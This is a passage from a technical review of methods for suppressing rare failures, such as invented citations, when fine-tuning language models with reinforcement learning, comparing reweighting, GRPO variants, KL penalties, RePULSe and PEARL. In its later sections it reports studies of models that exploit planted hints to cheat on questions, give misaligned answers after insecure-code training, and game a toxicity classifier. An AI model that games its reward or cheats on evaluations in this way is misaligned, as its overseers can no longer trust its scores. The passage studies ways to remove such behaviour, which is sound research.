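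Performative prediction comes closer, since it covers cases where using a model changes the data it later receives. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey, describes the central device, which Perdomo and colleagues proposed in 2020. A distribution map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ replaces the fixed data distribution of ordinary supervised learning and gives the distribution that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$. A later survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), describes the resulting loop, in which the developer fits a model, its deployment shifts the data, and the developer fits it again to the shifted data. Throughout this loop, the model in use is no longer the best one for the current data.

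On-policy training fits this definition if $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ stands for the policy's own outputs. It is an unusual case because the data change with every update, even if nobody deploys the model, and because the trainer knows the map from $\theta$ to the data exactly, since that map is the policy. The REINFORCE gradient already accounts for the shift because it is the derivative of an average over outputs whose distribution depends on $\theta$. In the cases the surveys discuss, the map describes how people react, and the developer can only estimate it.

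A bank may enter such a loop when its fraud detector deters criminals. The fraud rate then falls because of the detector's success, much as the assistant's failure rate does. The bank still has labelled records of old frauds and decides how often the next detector trains on them, but those records don't include the new kind of fraud that criminals devise to evade detection.

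## What reweighting does to a classifier and to a policy

In the one-logit model of the classifier, reweighting removes the effect of rarity completely. If each fraud counts $w$ times, the learning curve becomes

$$\frac{de}{dt} = -\eta\, w\, m\, e^2(1-e)$$

and with $w = 1/m$ the class frequency cancels. The bank's classifier then learns frauds as fast as it would from data that contained nothing else. The weight has no other effect in this model, because $e$ goes to zero for every positive $w$. Engineers usually want more than speed from a weight. They want the finished classifier to lean towards the rare class in doubtful cases, and a deep network often doesn't do this.

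### Class weights in deep networks

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, half of each. They used 17 class weightings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs, with nine random starts for each, and trained for 1,000 passes through the data. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the network labelled as dogs, but by the end they had no clear effect. On an average test picture, 82% of the 17 weightings agreed on the label. Networks with the same weighting but different random starts agreed only 78% of the time, so the weighting seems to have mattered no more than the random start. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first uses majority votes over the nine starts, which removes some noise.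 The effect of weighting also faded in BERT, a language model that the researchers trained to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning.

An example's weight in the loss affects which errors a classifier makes when some are unavoidable. A deep network can usually classify every training example correctly, which removes that trade-off. Training still lowers the loss after that point by scaling up the parameters, and the examples nearest the boundary between the classes come to dominate the gradient. The boundary gradually moves to where its margin, the distance to the nearest examples, is largest. That position depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights.

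Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove this for linear models. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, the distance between the current direction of the parameters and the direction with the largest margin is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\log n + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,w) + M}{\gamma^* \log t}$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $M$ limits the size of the weights, $\gamma^*$ is the largest possible margin, and $p^*$ is a distribution concentrated on the examples that determine the boundary. The weights $w$ appear only in the numerator, so their influence vanishes as the number of steps $t$ grows. This happens slowly, because halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps, such as from 100 to 10,000. Weights that favour examples near the boundary make the numerator smaller and speed up training. If no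 straight boundary separates the classes, the model must misclassify some examples, and the weights then determine which boundary it learns.

L2 regularisation, which penalises the squared size of the parameters, restores some of the effect of class weights. In the one-logit classifier, with a penalty of $\lambda z^2/2$, training stops where $w m e = \lambda z$, so $z$ no longer grows without limit. If $wm/\lambda$ is 1,000, the remaining error on frauds is about 0.52%, and a weight ten times larger reduces it to 0.072%. L2 regularisation also restored part of the effect in the cat and dog experiment. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and does not penalise large parameters, did not. Byrd and Lipton find it perplexing that the effect of a class weight depends on a seemingly unrelated setting.

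To test imbalanced data, they also removed some of the pictures of one class and weighted the loss to compensate, but the network still favoured the class with more pictures. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated much of the study with weights up to 128:1 and three random starts. The differently weighted networks converged by about pass 230. L2 regularisation restored some of the effect of weighting on balanced data, but with imbalances of up to 16:1, weighting did not correct the predictions, with or without L2. Weighting did help on a small artificial data set with a 10:1 imbalance, even with a neural network.

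These results apply to long training. BERT's predictions under the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes over the data to settle, but engineers usually fine-tune it for three or four. A class weight can be useful in practice because engineers stop this early.

### The size of the penalty on a failure

For the policy, the natural weight is the difference in reward between an acceptable answer and a failure, which has so far been 1. If the trainer makes it $c$ and every prompt calls for sources, the curve becomes

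$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\, c\, p^2(1-p)^2$$

Any positive $c$ drives $p$ towards zero, and doubling $c$ has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. Cutting $p$ from 1% to 0.01% takes $\eta t$ of about 990 with $c = 10$, compared with 9,900 with $c = 1$. As with separable data, the weight changes how fast training approaches its limit but not the limit itself.

This holds because the one-logit policy can stop failing without losing anything of value. A real assistant may be unable to tell whether an article it half remembers exists, so avoiding invented citations can mean leaving out real ones. Suppose that citing a real source scores 1, citing nothing scores 0, and citing an invented source scores $-c$. The best policy then cites an article whenever the chance that it exists is above $c/(1+c)$, which is 50% for $c = 1$ and 90% for $c = 9$. Unlike in the one-logit case, the weight $c$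 therefore changes where training ends. The assistant faces much the same decision as a bank that sets a threshold for flagging payments, and the standard results on weighting errors by their severity apply to it.

A KL penalty gives the weight a lasting effect even when the policy could avoid every failure. In the one-logit model, the slope of the KL divergence with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)(z - z_{\text{ref}})$, where $z_{\text{ref}}$ is the logit of the reference model. The logit therefore moves at the rate

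$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -\eta\, p(1-p)\big[\,c + \beta(z - z_{\text{ref}})\,\big]$$

and comes to rest at $z = z_{\text{ref}} - c/\beta$. Since $z$ is the logarithm of the odds of failure,

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{-c/\beta}\;\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}$$

where $p^*$ is the final failure rate. The result doesn't depend on there being only two outputs. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of every output by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Mroueh derives a solution of this form for GRPO without clipping.

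With $c/\beta = 5$, a failure rate of 1% falls to about 0.007%. Doubling the penalty reduces it to about 0.00005%, a further cut of nearly 150-fold. The odds fall by the same factor whatever the starting rate, so a hundredfold cut needs $c/\beta$ of about 4.6 whether the assistant starts at 1% or 0.001%. In contrast, the classic class weight grows in proportion to the rarity of the class.

The KL penalty acts on the policy much as L2 regularisation acts on the classifier. It keeps the logit from diverging, so the logit converges to a value that depends on the weight divided by the penalty strength. But the policy is far more sensitive to this ratio. The gradient of the L2 penalty does not shrink as the classifier's errors become rare, whereas the gradient of the KL penalty shrinks at the same rate as that of the reward, because both contain the factor $p(1-p)$.

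For the same reason, the policy may take very long to reach the failure rate the formula predicts. With $c = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, an assistant that starts with a failure rate of 0.1% would end up at about 0.0000045%. Getting halfway in log-odds, to 0.00067%, takes $\eta t$ of about 250,000. A trainer with a smaller budget will stop at a higher failure rate than the formula predicts.

### Group standardisation as automatic reweighting

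GRPO reweights failures without being told how rare they are. As the failure rate of a prompt falls, the standard deviation of its rewards falls too, and dividing by it makes each failure count for more. In very large groups, the advantage of a failure, $-\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, goes from −9.9 at a failure rate of 1% to −100 at 0.01%. Dividing the unweighted curve by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\, p^{3/2}(1-p)^{3/2}$$

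This too has an exact solution:

$$\eta t = \frac{2(1-2p_t)}{\sqrt{p_t(1-p_t)}} - \frac{2(1-2p_0)}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}}$$

For small $p$, this gives $p \approx 4/(\eta t)^2$. The failure rate now falls as $1/t^2$ instead of $1/t$, so each hundredfold cut takes ten times as much training as the one before, rather than a hundred times as much.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show what such a division does to the goal of training. Let $s = 1 - p$ be the probability of an acceptable answer. Plain REINFORCE raises the average of $s$ over the prompts, while several popular variants raise the average of some increasing function $h(s)$. For GRPO with very large groups, the function is

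$$h(s) = 2\arcsin\sqrt{s}, \qquad h'(s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}}$$

The slope $h'$ is the extra weight that standardisation gives to a prompt. It is large when $s$ is near 0 or 1, so GRPO favours prompts on which the policy nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. Raising $s$ from 99% to 99.99% increases the plain objective about as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. The same change increases the arcsine objective about as much as raising $s$ from 50% to 59%.

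Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation gives an objective close to the log-odds of success. This is the closest to the classic remedy because it weights a rare failure by about $1/p$. The table compares the three in the one-logit model, using exact averages instead of samples.

| Advantage divided by | Objective for each prompt | Failure rate over time | $\eta t$ from 1% to 0.01% | $\eta t$ from 0.01% to 0.0001% |
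|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | $s$ | falls as $1/t$ | 9,900 | 990,000 |
| standard deviation | $2\arcsin\sqrt{s}$ | falls as $1/t^2$ | 180 | 1,800 |
| variance | $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$ | falls exponentially | 4.6 | 4.6 |

Other variants do little to reduce rare failures. In rejection sampling, the trainer discards the failures and fine-tunes on the acceptable answers. Davis and Recht show that this raises a function close to $\log s$, where $s$ is the policy's success rate on a prompt. The slope of $\log s$ is $1/s$, which is 100 when the policy succeeds 1% of the time but almost exactly 1 when it succeeds 99.9% of the time. The method therefore gives almost no extra weight to prompts on which the policy rarely fails.

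All these objectives share the same best policy, which puts all its probability on acceptable answers if it is flexible enough. Davis and Recht compare choosing between GRPO and REINFORCE to choosing between the hinge and logistic losses in classification, which lead to the same boundary on linearly separable data. They are not sure why the arcsine would be a good choice, and they see no reason to prefer any other function to plain $s$. But the curves in the table are very different, which matters for an assistant with a limited training budget.

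### What a finite group allows

The $1/t^2$ curve assumes that the trainer knows the standard deviation of the rewards exactly. In practice the trainer estimates it from $G$ answers. If one of them is a failure, the group's failure rate is $1/G$, however rare failures are in general, and the advantage of the failure is

$$-\frac{1 - 1/G}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\left(1-\frac{1}{G}\right)}} = -\sqrt{G-1}$$

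That is −2.65 for eight answers, −3.9 for 16 and −7.9 for 64. A group with more failures gives each one a smaller weight, so no failure can count for more than this in a group of the same size. At $p = 0.001$ the idealised weight is 31.6, and a group would need about 1,000 answers to reach it.

The same cap follows from a formula that Davis and Recht give for the objective of finite groups. Near $s = 1$ its slope comes to $\sqrt{G-1}$. Once $p$ is far below $1/G$, the curve is therefore

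$$\frac{dp}{dt} \approx -\eta\,\sqrt{G-1}\;p^2$$

This is the unweighted curve with a higher learning rate, so the failure rate again falls as $1/t$ in the tail. With groups of 16, cutting it from 1% to 0.01% takes $\eta t$ of about 2,600, and cutting it from 0.01% to 0.0001% takes about 256,000. The idealised curve needs only 1,800 for the second cut. Groups of 64 would roughly halve the larger figure to 125,000, because each failure would move the policy about twice as far, although failures would be no more frequent among the sampled answers.

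Even without the cap, a real training run couldn't follow the idealised curve for long. With a learning rate of 0.1 and one update per answer, the unweighted policy needed 23 failures for each tenfold cut in the failure rate. Under the idealised weights, going from 1% to zero would take an average of two failures. At a failure rate of 0.01%, a single failure would lower the logit by 10 and divide the odds of failure by 22,000. The policy would change abruptly after long stretches without a failure, and in a real network such large steps could easily damage other behaviour. Capping the weight makes training slower but steadier.

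Standardisation also changes the effect of a KL penalty. In Mroueh's analysis, each round of training runs to its optimum, and $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)+\varepsilon}$ replaces the fixed penalty $c$, where $p$ is the failure rate from the previous round and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. A lower failure rate therefore means a larger penalty in the next round. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that fails 1% of the time, the first round lowers the rate to about 0.00004%, and later rounds lower it further. In groups of 16, the cap limits the penalty to about 3.9, and the rate settles at about 0.02%. A trainer who relied on the formula for very large groups would expect a failure rate hundreds of times lower than training can reach.

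### Weights borrowed from imbalance learning

PACS, a method from Li and colleagues, trains a policy as a classifier of its own answers, with class weights that follow a scheme King and Zeng proposed in 2001 for unbalanced classes. The weights had mixed results in tests. On BeyondAIME, the hardest of the mathematics benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 64.0% of the problems at least once in 64 attempts with the weights and 59.0% without. Its single-attempt accuracy hardly changed, at 28.9% with the weights and 28.5% without. On two easier benchmarks, AMC 23 and AIME 2024, its single-attempt accuracy was about one percentage point lower with the weights, while a 4-billion-parameter model did slightly better with them on both.

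PACS may have a different advantage for rare failures. Its loss does not become constant when all the answers in a group earn the same reward, so such a group can still produce an update. But PACS scores each answer relative to the others in its group. If all of them are acceptable, PACS only compares acceptable answers with each other, and the update has no example of an invented source to make less likely.

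The focal factor in F-GRPO, the method of Plyusov and colleagues, makes matters worse for rare failures. In a group of eight with one failure, this factor, $(1-\text{success rate})^\gamma$, is 0.35 for $\gamma = 0.5$, the setting they recommend starting with, and 0.125 for $\gamma = 1$. The advantage of the failure shrinks from −2.65 to −0.94 or −0.33. At the recommended setting, F-GRPO almost exactly undoes the extra weight that standardisation gives to a rare failure, since

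$$\sqrt{p} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p}} \approx 1$$

Focal loss gives less weight to easy examples, which suits a fraud detector because frauds tend to be hard examples. For a policy, a prompt with a rare failure counts as easy, so the same formula gives it less weight. That suits F-GRPO, which is meant to preserve rare correct solutions, but a trainer who wanted to suppress rare failures would have to reverse the factor and give more weight to groups in which most answers succeed.

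Some of the benefit of F-GRPO also comes from smaller updates. Plyusov and colleagues trained a model with ordinary GRPO and a learning rate lowered to match the average size of the focal updates. On mathematics problems, the share solved at least once in 256 attempts was 64.1% with ordinary GRPO, 69.2% with the lower rate and 70.3% with focal weighting, so the lower rate alone produced most of the gain. On other kinds of task it produced much less of the gain, with shares of 55.9%, 57.9% and 63.3% respectively. Any test of a weighting scheme needs a control like this, because a nearly constant weight amounts to a change in the learning rate.

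### Reasons to give failures less weight

Putting more weight on failures can also do harm. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien et al., 2026) compared many weighting schemes on competitive programming problems, using models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. One series of runs kept the weight on correct answers fixed and scaled the weight on wrong ones up or down. Models trained with more weight on failures learned fast at first, but later their rewards fell, their answers became less varied, and ordinary GRPO caught up.

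The researchers traced this to the shape of the updates. When failures were given more weight, the change to the 7-billion-parameter model was almost entirely in its output layer and close to rank one, meaning nearly all of it lay along a single direction. They attribute this to wrong programs having little in common. When the trainer adds up penalties for many unrelated mistakes, the specific parts cancel and leave only a general push away from whatever the failures share. Correct programs resemble one another much more, so their updates carry more usable detail.

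It is uncertain how far this applies to the assistant. The 7-billion-parameter model solved about 30% of the problems at the start and the larger one about 50%, so failures were common and varied. Invented sources are rare and may have more in common, so a push in one direction could be roughly what the trainer wants. Decugis and colleagues recommend putting extra weight on failures only late in training, when the policy already succeeds often. Sampling noise probably also plays a part. In Davis and Recht's derivation, the expected update depends only on the gap between the weights for correct and wrong answers, so shifting weight between them doesn't change the average update if the gap stays the same.

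*Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026) takes the contrary view furthest and treats rare failures as noise. Its method shrinks the update from a sampled action that is both improbable and worse than average, because one such action can distort the whole update. This makes sense when the aim is to make the right action likely among many wrong ones, since penalising one wrong action does little to identify the right one. For the assistant, however, the improbable action is what training is supposed to remove. If the damping factor shrank in proportion to $p$, the failure rate in the one-logit model would fall only as $1/\sqrt{t}$, and each hundredfold cut would take 10,000 times as much training as the one before.

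### Failures that never appear in a batch

Reweighting has no effect on a failure that the policy never produces during training, however large the weight. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, 99.5% of batches of 512 answers contain no failure, and multiplying the weight on failures by a million changes nothing in those batches. Davis and Recht similarly argue that no version of the policy gradient can make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer. In Mroueh's experiment with school mathematics problems, the success rate hardly changed on questions that the model never solved at the start.

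A bank with fraud cases on file can change how many of them its classifier trains on. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, changing the number of examples affected the finished network, but changing their weights in the loss did not. An assistant that hardly ever invents a source produces few such failures in its ordinary answers, so to change the number of examples, the trainer has to get them from somewhere else.

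## Oversampling failures that the policy seldom produces

Copying the fraud records in a bank's training data makes fraud more frequent but keeps the mix of schemes the same, so a scheme behind a third of the recorded frauds is also behind a third of the copies. Someone training an assistant to avoid a rare failure has hardly any examples to copy, and finding new ones takes a lot of sampling because the policy seldom produces them.

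To collect failures more efficiently, researchers have tried training a second model to write them and having the policy continue answers that have already begun to go wrong.

### Training a second model to fail

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, introduce a method called RePULSe, which trains a proposal distribution alongside the policy. The proposal is a separate language model and can start as a copy of the policy. Training moves it towards the target

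$$\sigma(y \mid x) \propto \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, e^{-\beta_q\, r(x,y)}$$

The temperature $\beta_q$ sets how strongly the target is weighted towards low rewards, and is unrelated to the coefficient $\beta$ of the KL penalty. Failures with the same reward keep their relative probabilities, so the target contains more of them in the same proportions, like the bank's copies. If acceptable outputs earn 1 and failures 0, the target multiplies the odds of failure by $e^{\beta_q}$. At $p = 0.001$, a temperature of about 6.9 makes half of the target's outputs failures. Logit adjustment raises the bank's fraud score by the same 6.9.

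A training step goes like this:

1. The proposal writes several outputs to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. The trainer updates the proposal towards the target.
3. Each output gets a weight proportional to $\sigma/q$, where $q$ is the probability that the proposal gave it. The trainer rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. They make up for the proposal's being only an approximation of the target.
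4. The policy writes its own outputs to the same prompt, and the trainer computes the usual REINFORCE gradient from them.
5. The trainer updates the policy with this gradient and also lowers the log-probability of the proposal's outputs, in proportion to their weights.

The policy therefore moves in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] \;-\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\sigma}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

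where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the second term. In step 2, the trainer minimises the KL divergence of the proposal from the target in the direction that becomes large when the proposal misses some kind of failure. The opposite direction would let the proposal specialise in one kind.

Zhao and colleagues show that, on average, the second term has the same effect as a lower reward for bad outputs. If half of the target's outputs are failures, the term lowers the reward of a failure by $\alpha/(2p)$, which is 50 for $\alpha = 0.1$ and $p = 0.001$. This is reweighting again, with a weight that grows as failures become rarer. But a penalty applied to the policy's own samples changes nothing in a batch without a failure, and most batches of 500 answers from the policy have none. A batch of 500 from a proposal that matches the target contains about 250 failures, so the trainer can give each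 one a small weight.

### Tests of RePULSe

In the smallest experiment, DistilGPT2, a small language model, completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward. An output counted as bad if it contained a token from a short list, mostly swear words, so the researchers could calculate the total probability of a bad output instead of estimating it from samples. REINFORCE and PPO, another common reinforcement learning method, cut this probability quickly at first but hardly reduced it after that. RePULSe kept lowering it and ended much lower, with nearly the same average reward.

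The one-logit model predicts this levelling off for a policy that has to sample its own failures. However, the reward was a poor measure of quality. By the end, with no KL penalty to restrain it, the policy typically wrote "member member", which exploited a quirk of the toxicity classifier, while the proposal put a vulgar word second.

Two larger tests used models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, which wrote up to 20 and 100 tokens respectively. The 20,000 training prompts mixed ordinary requests with ones meant to provoke harmful answers, and an output counted as bad if its reward fell below a low threshold. Every method used the same total number of samples, but RePULSe samples from two models, so it made half as many updates to the policy. It still achieved better combinations of average return (reward minus the KL penalty) and probability of bad outputs, though with the smaller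 model the advantage appeared where bad outputs were least likely. The methods it outperformed included REINFORCE with an extra penalty for low rewards, which reweights the policy's own samples.

Bad outputs were rare in these tests. The researchers also compared the worst 0.01% of outputs from the smaller model and the worst 0.3% from the larger one, choosing these cut-offs to match the thresholds for bad outputs. The assistant's rate of 0.1% lies between the two. At 0.01%, the 50,000 outputs used to test each run would contain only about five failures, though averaging over ten runs makes the comparison steadier.

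The result also depended on training nearly to convergence. With weaker KL penalties, the policy was still improving when training stopped, and RePULSe did much worse than methods that had made twice as many updates. Nobody knows yet whether RePULSe works for large models with long answers.

A proposal also needs some failures to learn from, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a model that rarely fails may provide too few. Graded rewards help because the proposal can learn which way to move from the worst outputs, even when those are acceptable. In limited tests, a target that kept all outputs below the threshold did worse, perhaps because the proposal learns nothing from a batch without such an output. A catalogue check on references has the same drawback, since it only passes or fails an answer. The assistant's trainer might avoid this problem by starting the proposal from a prompt that encourages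 invented references.

RePULSe lowers the probability of each output the proposal supplies, in proportion to that output's weight. An earlier version instead applied REINFORCE to these outputs, with their own average reward as the baseline. Nearly all of the samples were bad, so the least bad ones scored above average and became more likely, and the policy soon learned to write bad outputs. GRPO would have the same problem if it were given a group of failures with graded rewards. Using the policy's usual reward as the baseline avoids this, and in preliminary tests it worked about as well as RePULSe.

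### Continuing from failed beginnings

PEARL, the method of He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, needs no second model during training. It takes the beginnings of old failures and has the policy continue them:

1. Before training, the trainer samples answers from the misbehaving model and stores those that a judge marks as failures.
2. An optional warm-up trains the policy briefly to imitate good answers.
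3. For each prompt, the policy writes an ordinary group of answers. It then writes further groups, usually two, each of which starts from a stored failure cut off at a random point.
4. The trainer scores the continuations and computes advantages within each group. The gradient covers only the tokens that the policy has just written, not the stored beginning.

The idea has a precedent in imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying an expert. An expert driver stays in lane, so recordings of the expert never show how to get back into it, and a learner that drifts out has no example to follow. In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy, which He and colleagues cite. They collect the situations that the learner gets into and add the expert's actions in those situations to the training data.

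The parallel is inexact because Ross et al. collect the current learner's mistakes, whereas PEARL's stored failures come from the model before suppression. The current policy may hardly ever reach the states where those failures occurred. He et al. are considering later fine-tuning, which can bring the policy back to them.

They tested this on models that they had trained to misbehave. One kind cheated on multiple-choice questions whenever the prompt contained a hint pointing to a wrong option. The exploit rate is the share of questions that the model gets right without the hint but answers with the planted option when the hint is there. After suppression, the researchers trained the models on the cheating examples again to see how quickly the behaviour returned. These are the exploit rates for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, averaged over three runs:

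| Method | After suppression | After 500 re-training examples | After 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning from failed beginnings | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% |

The control in the last row uses the same stored failures, but adds a fixed sentence of correction and a good answer for the model to imitate. It did no better than ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so including failed beginnings in the training data was not enough. The policy seems to benefit from generating its own continuations and being scored on them.

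PEARL may outperform GRPO partly because it samples more answers, up to 12 per prompt against GRPO's four. When GRPO sampled eight, its exploit rate after 2,000 re-training examples was over 20%, which may be close to PEARL's 21.8%.

Supervised fine-tuning outlasted PEARL on Qwen3-4B, a smaller model. Both had exploit rates of about 7.5% after 500 re-training examples, but supervised fine-tuning had the lower rate after 2,000. He and colleagues attribute this to the hint, which gives supervised examples a precise target. Without a warm-up, GRPO failed on this model, leaving the exploit rate at 74.8%, while PEARL reached 1.6%. They attribute GRPO's failure to groups with too little variation in reward. The assistant's trainer has the same problem, except that here the failures were too common rather than too rare.

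For the second kind of misbehaviour, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code, after which it gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. No single feature of the prompt triggered these answers, so the researchers had to use general safety data to suppress them. Supervised fine-tuning alone reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 3.83%. With a warm-up, GRPO reduced it to 3.15% and PEARL to 1.02%. The warm-up made both methods worse here, since without it GRPO reached 0.25% and PEARL 0.13%. The test had 800 answers, so these last two rates amount to two misaligned answers for GRPO and one for PEARL.

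The difference was clearer after re-training on 18,000 examples of insecure code. With a warm-up, the rate rose to 6.28% for GRPO and 1.67% for PEARL. Without a warm-up, and with both methods sampling 24 answers per prompt, it was 1.50% for GRPO and 0.12% for PEARL, so extra sampling doesn't explain PEARL's advantage on this behaviour.

Both behaviours were common at the start, at about 70% and 30%, so the study shows how to remove a frequent behaviour but not one that began rare. PEARL's first step relies on the behaviour being frequent. For the hint task, the researchers sampled 50 answers to each prompt, which gives plenty of failures to store at an exploit rate of 70%. At the assistant's rate of 0.1%, 50 answers would include a failure for only about 5% of prompts. If an earlier version of the assistant invented sources more often, the trainer could borrow failures from it.

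### Failed beginnings on nearly solved problems

*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* starts from uncommon failures. The researchers sampled 128 answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to each of 7,500 mathematics problems. The model gave between one and seven wrong answers on 2,147 of them, a failure rate of about 1% to 5%. For each of these problems, the researchers took one wrong answer, cut it at nine different points, and let the model continue 32 times from each cut. For training, they kept the partial answer from which the model's success rate was closest to 50%. A group of answers continued from there nearly always contains both right and wrong ones.

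Training on the problems with these beginnings attached raised the model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 40.6% to 44.5%, while ordinary training on the same problems raised it to 40.7%. Training on an equal number of new problems of medium difficulty gave 44.0%, or 44.4% when the model had room for longer answers. Where the wrong answers were cut mattered little, since cutting every one in the middle gave 44.3%.

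This is closer to the assistant's situation than PEARL's tests are, but it was meant to improve reasoning, and its results are benchmark scores. The researchers did not report how often the model still failed on the 2,147 original problems. The method also had no failures to use on the 2,455 problems where all 128 answers were right. For the assistant, 128 samples per prompt would produce a failure on only about 12% of prompts.

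### Forced failures and the natural rate

A policy may learn to recover from a bad beginning and yet write bad beginnings as often as before. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the policy reaches such a beginning by itself and $f$ the probability that it then completes the failure. If every failure goes through one of these beginnings, then

$$p = \rho f$$

Training on forced beginnings lowers $f$. It does not directly change $\rho$, because the tokens of the beginning do not contribute to the gradient.

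Suppose $\rho$ is 0.002 and $f$ is 0.5, which gives the assistant's failure rate of 0.001. In the one-logit model, cutting $f$ to 1% takes $\eta t$ of about 108 and brings $p$ down to 0.00002. The same cut takes about 49,000 without forced beginnings, so using them saves a lot of training, even after counting the work of finding them. But if only 60% of natural failures go through beginnings like the stored ones and the rest stay as they were, $p$ falls only to about 0.0004. The failure rate on forced beginnings has then dropped by 98% and the natural rate by 59%.

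The assistant's trainer also has to decide where to cut off a failed response. A beginning that stops before the citation may contain no mistake. If the beginning already names an invented article, the only good continuation is one that withdraws it. Training on such cases could produce an assistant that cites nonexistent articles and then apologises for them.

A neural network shares parameters between all these situations, so $\rho$ may fall anyway. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, studied the opposite case, starting a model from the beginnings of correct solutions to problems it can hardly ever solve. Training only on problems with a beginning attached still improved the model on the original problems. Their full method, which trains on both kinds of problem, reached more than three times the final accuracy of the best alternative on the original problems.

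They also prove that attaching the beginnings doesn't change the goal, because any policy that does best on the mixture of problems also does best on the original ones. The proof assumes that each beginning comes from a correct solution that some optimal policy would write, which isn't true of an invented source. A policy that can treat plain prompts and forced beginnings separately could still do best on both, but then training on forced beginnings may not help with plain prompts. If the two share parameters, both progress and side effects can carry over.

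The failure-prefix experiment found both. The researchers trained the model only on problems with failed beginnings, and its accuracy on MATH500, a benchmark of ordinary problems, rose from 83.5% to 86.6%, compared with 84.3% after ordinary training on the same problems. The model also got better at recovering from its own mistakes. When it was given the first 30% of a wrong answer, its accuracy fell by 6.5 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the original model. But the first 30% of a correct answer raised its accuracy by only 12.1 points, compared with 20.0 for the original. The model had become less likely to follow its earlier reasoning even when that reasoning was right. An assistant trained this way might start to doubt real articles.

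### Correcting for the mismatch

When the samples come from a proposal, the standard correction is importance weighting. It multiplies each output's contribution by $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/q(y \mid x)$, its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the proposal. The average update is then the same as it would be with the policy's own samples.

This exactness is a disadvantage when suppressing a rare failure. Suppose the policy fails 0.1% of the time and the proposal 50%. Each failure from the proposal then gets a weight of 0.002 and each acceptable output a weight of about 2, so failures count as little, on average, as they would in samples from the policy. The table shows the effect in the one-logit model. The proposal keeps producing failures half the time, and the baseline without weights is the proposal's average reward.

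| Training samples | Rate of change of the failure logit | $\eta t$ from 0.1% to 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| From the policy | $-\eta\,p(1-p)$ | 99,000 |
| From the proposal, with importance weights | $-\eta\,p(1-p)$ | 99,000 |
| From the proposal, without weights | $-\eta/4$ | 18 |

The weights do reduce noise. With about 500 failures in a thousand answers instead of one, the trainer gets a much more accurate estimate of the same small gradient and can use a larger learning rate.

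That advantage may disappear for long answers, because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the policy gives each of 200 tokens a probability just 5% higher than the proposal does, the answer's weight is about 17,000, and one such answer can outweigh the rest of a batch. Setlur and colleagues describe importance-weighted training on old answers as often unstable for this reason. Clipping the weights limits their size but makes the update biased again. Weighting also can't make up for kinds of failure that the proposal never produces.

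RePULSe instead uses importance weights to correct for the difference between the proposal and the target, which deliberately contains far more failures than the policy produces. The ordinary REINFORCE term is meant to keep the average reward up. Zhao and colleagues usually got the best results when $\alpha$, which balances this term against the importance-weighted one, was between 0.1 and 0.2. Higher values reduced the average return too much.

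PEARL and failure-prefix conditioning also do not correct the mismatch. The policy writes the continuations itself, so they need no correction, but the beginnings are far more frequent in training than in use. Correcting for this would require weighting each group by the probability that the policy would write that beginning on its own. This probability is tiny for a particular string of 50 tokens, so the weighting would almost eliminate these groups' effect on training. PEARL instead includes an ordinary group for every prompt, so the policy also trains on answers that it starts itself.

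The mismatch grows during training if the set of failures stays fixed while the policy changes. RePULSe keeps its target tied to the current policy, and in limited tests a target based on the starting model did worse. In the failure-prefix experiment, further training on the old prefixes did not improve on the best score of 44.5%, but training on a new set from the updated model raised it to 45.0%. Each new set requires another search for failures, and the original search used 3.3 billion tokens. The researchers estimate that stopping at the first wrong answer to each problem would have cut this to 0.64 billion, but the first wrong answer takes longer to appear as the failure rate falls.

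## One behaviour, many possible outputs

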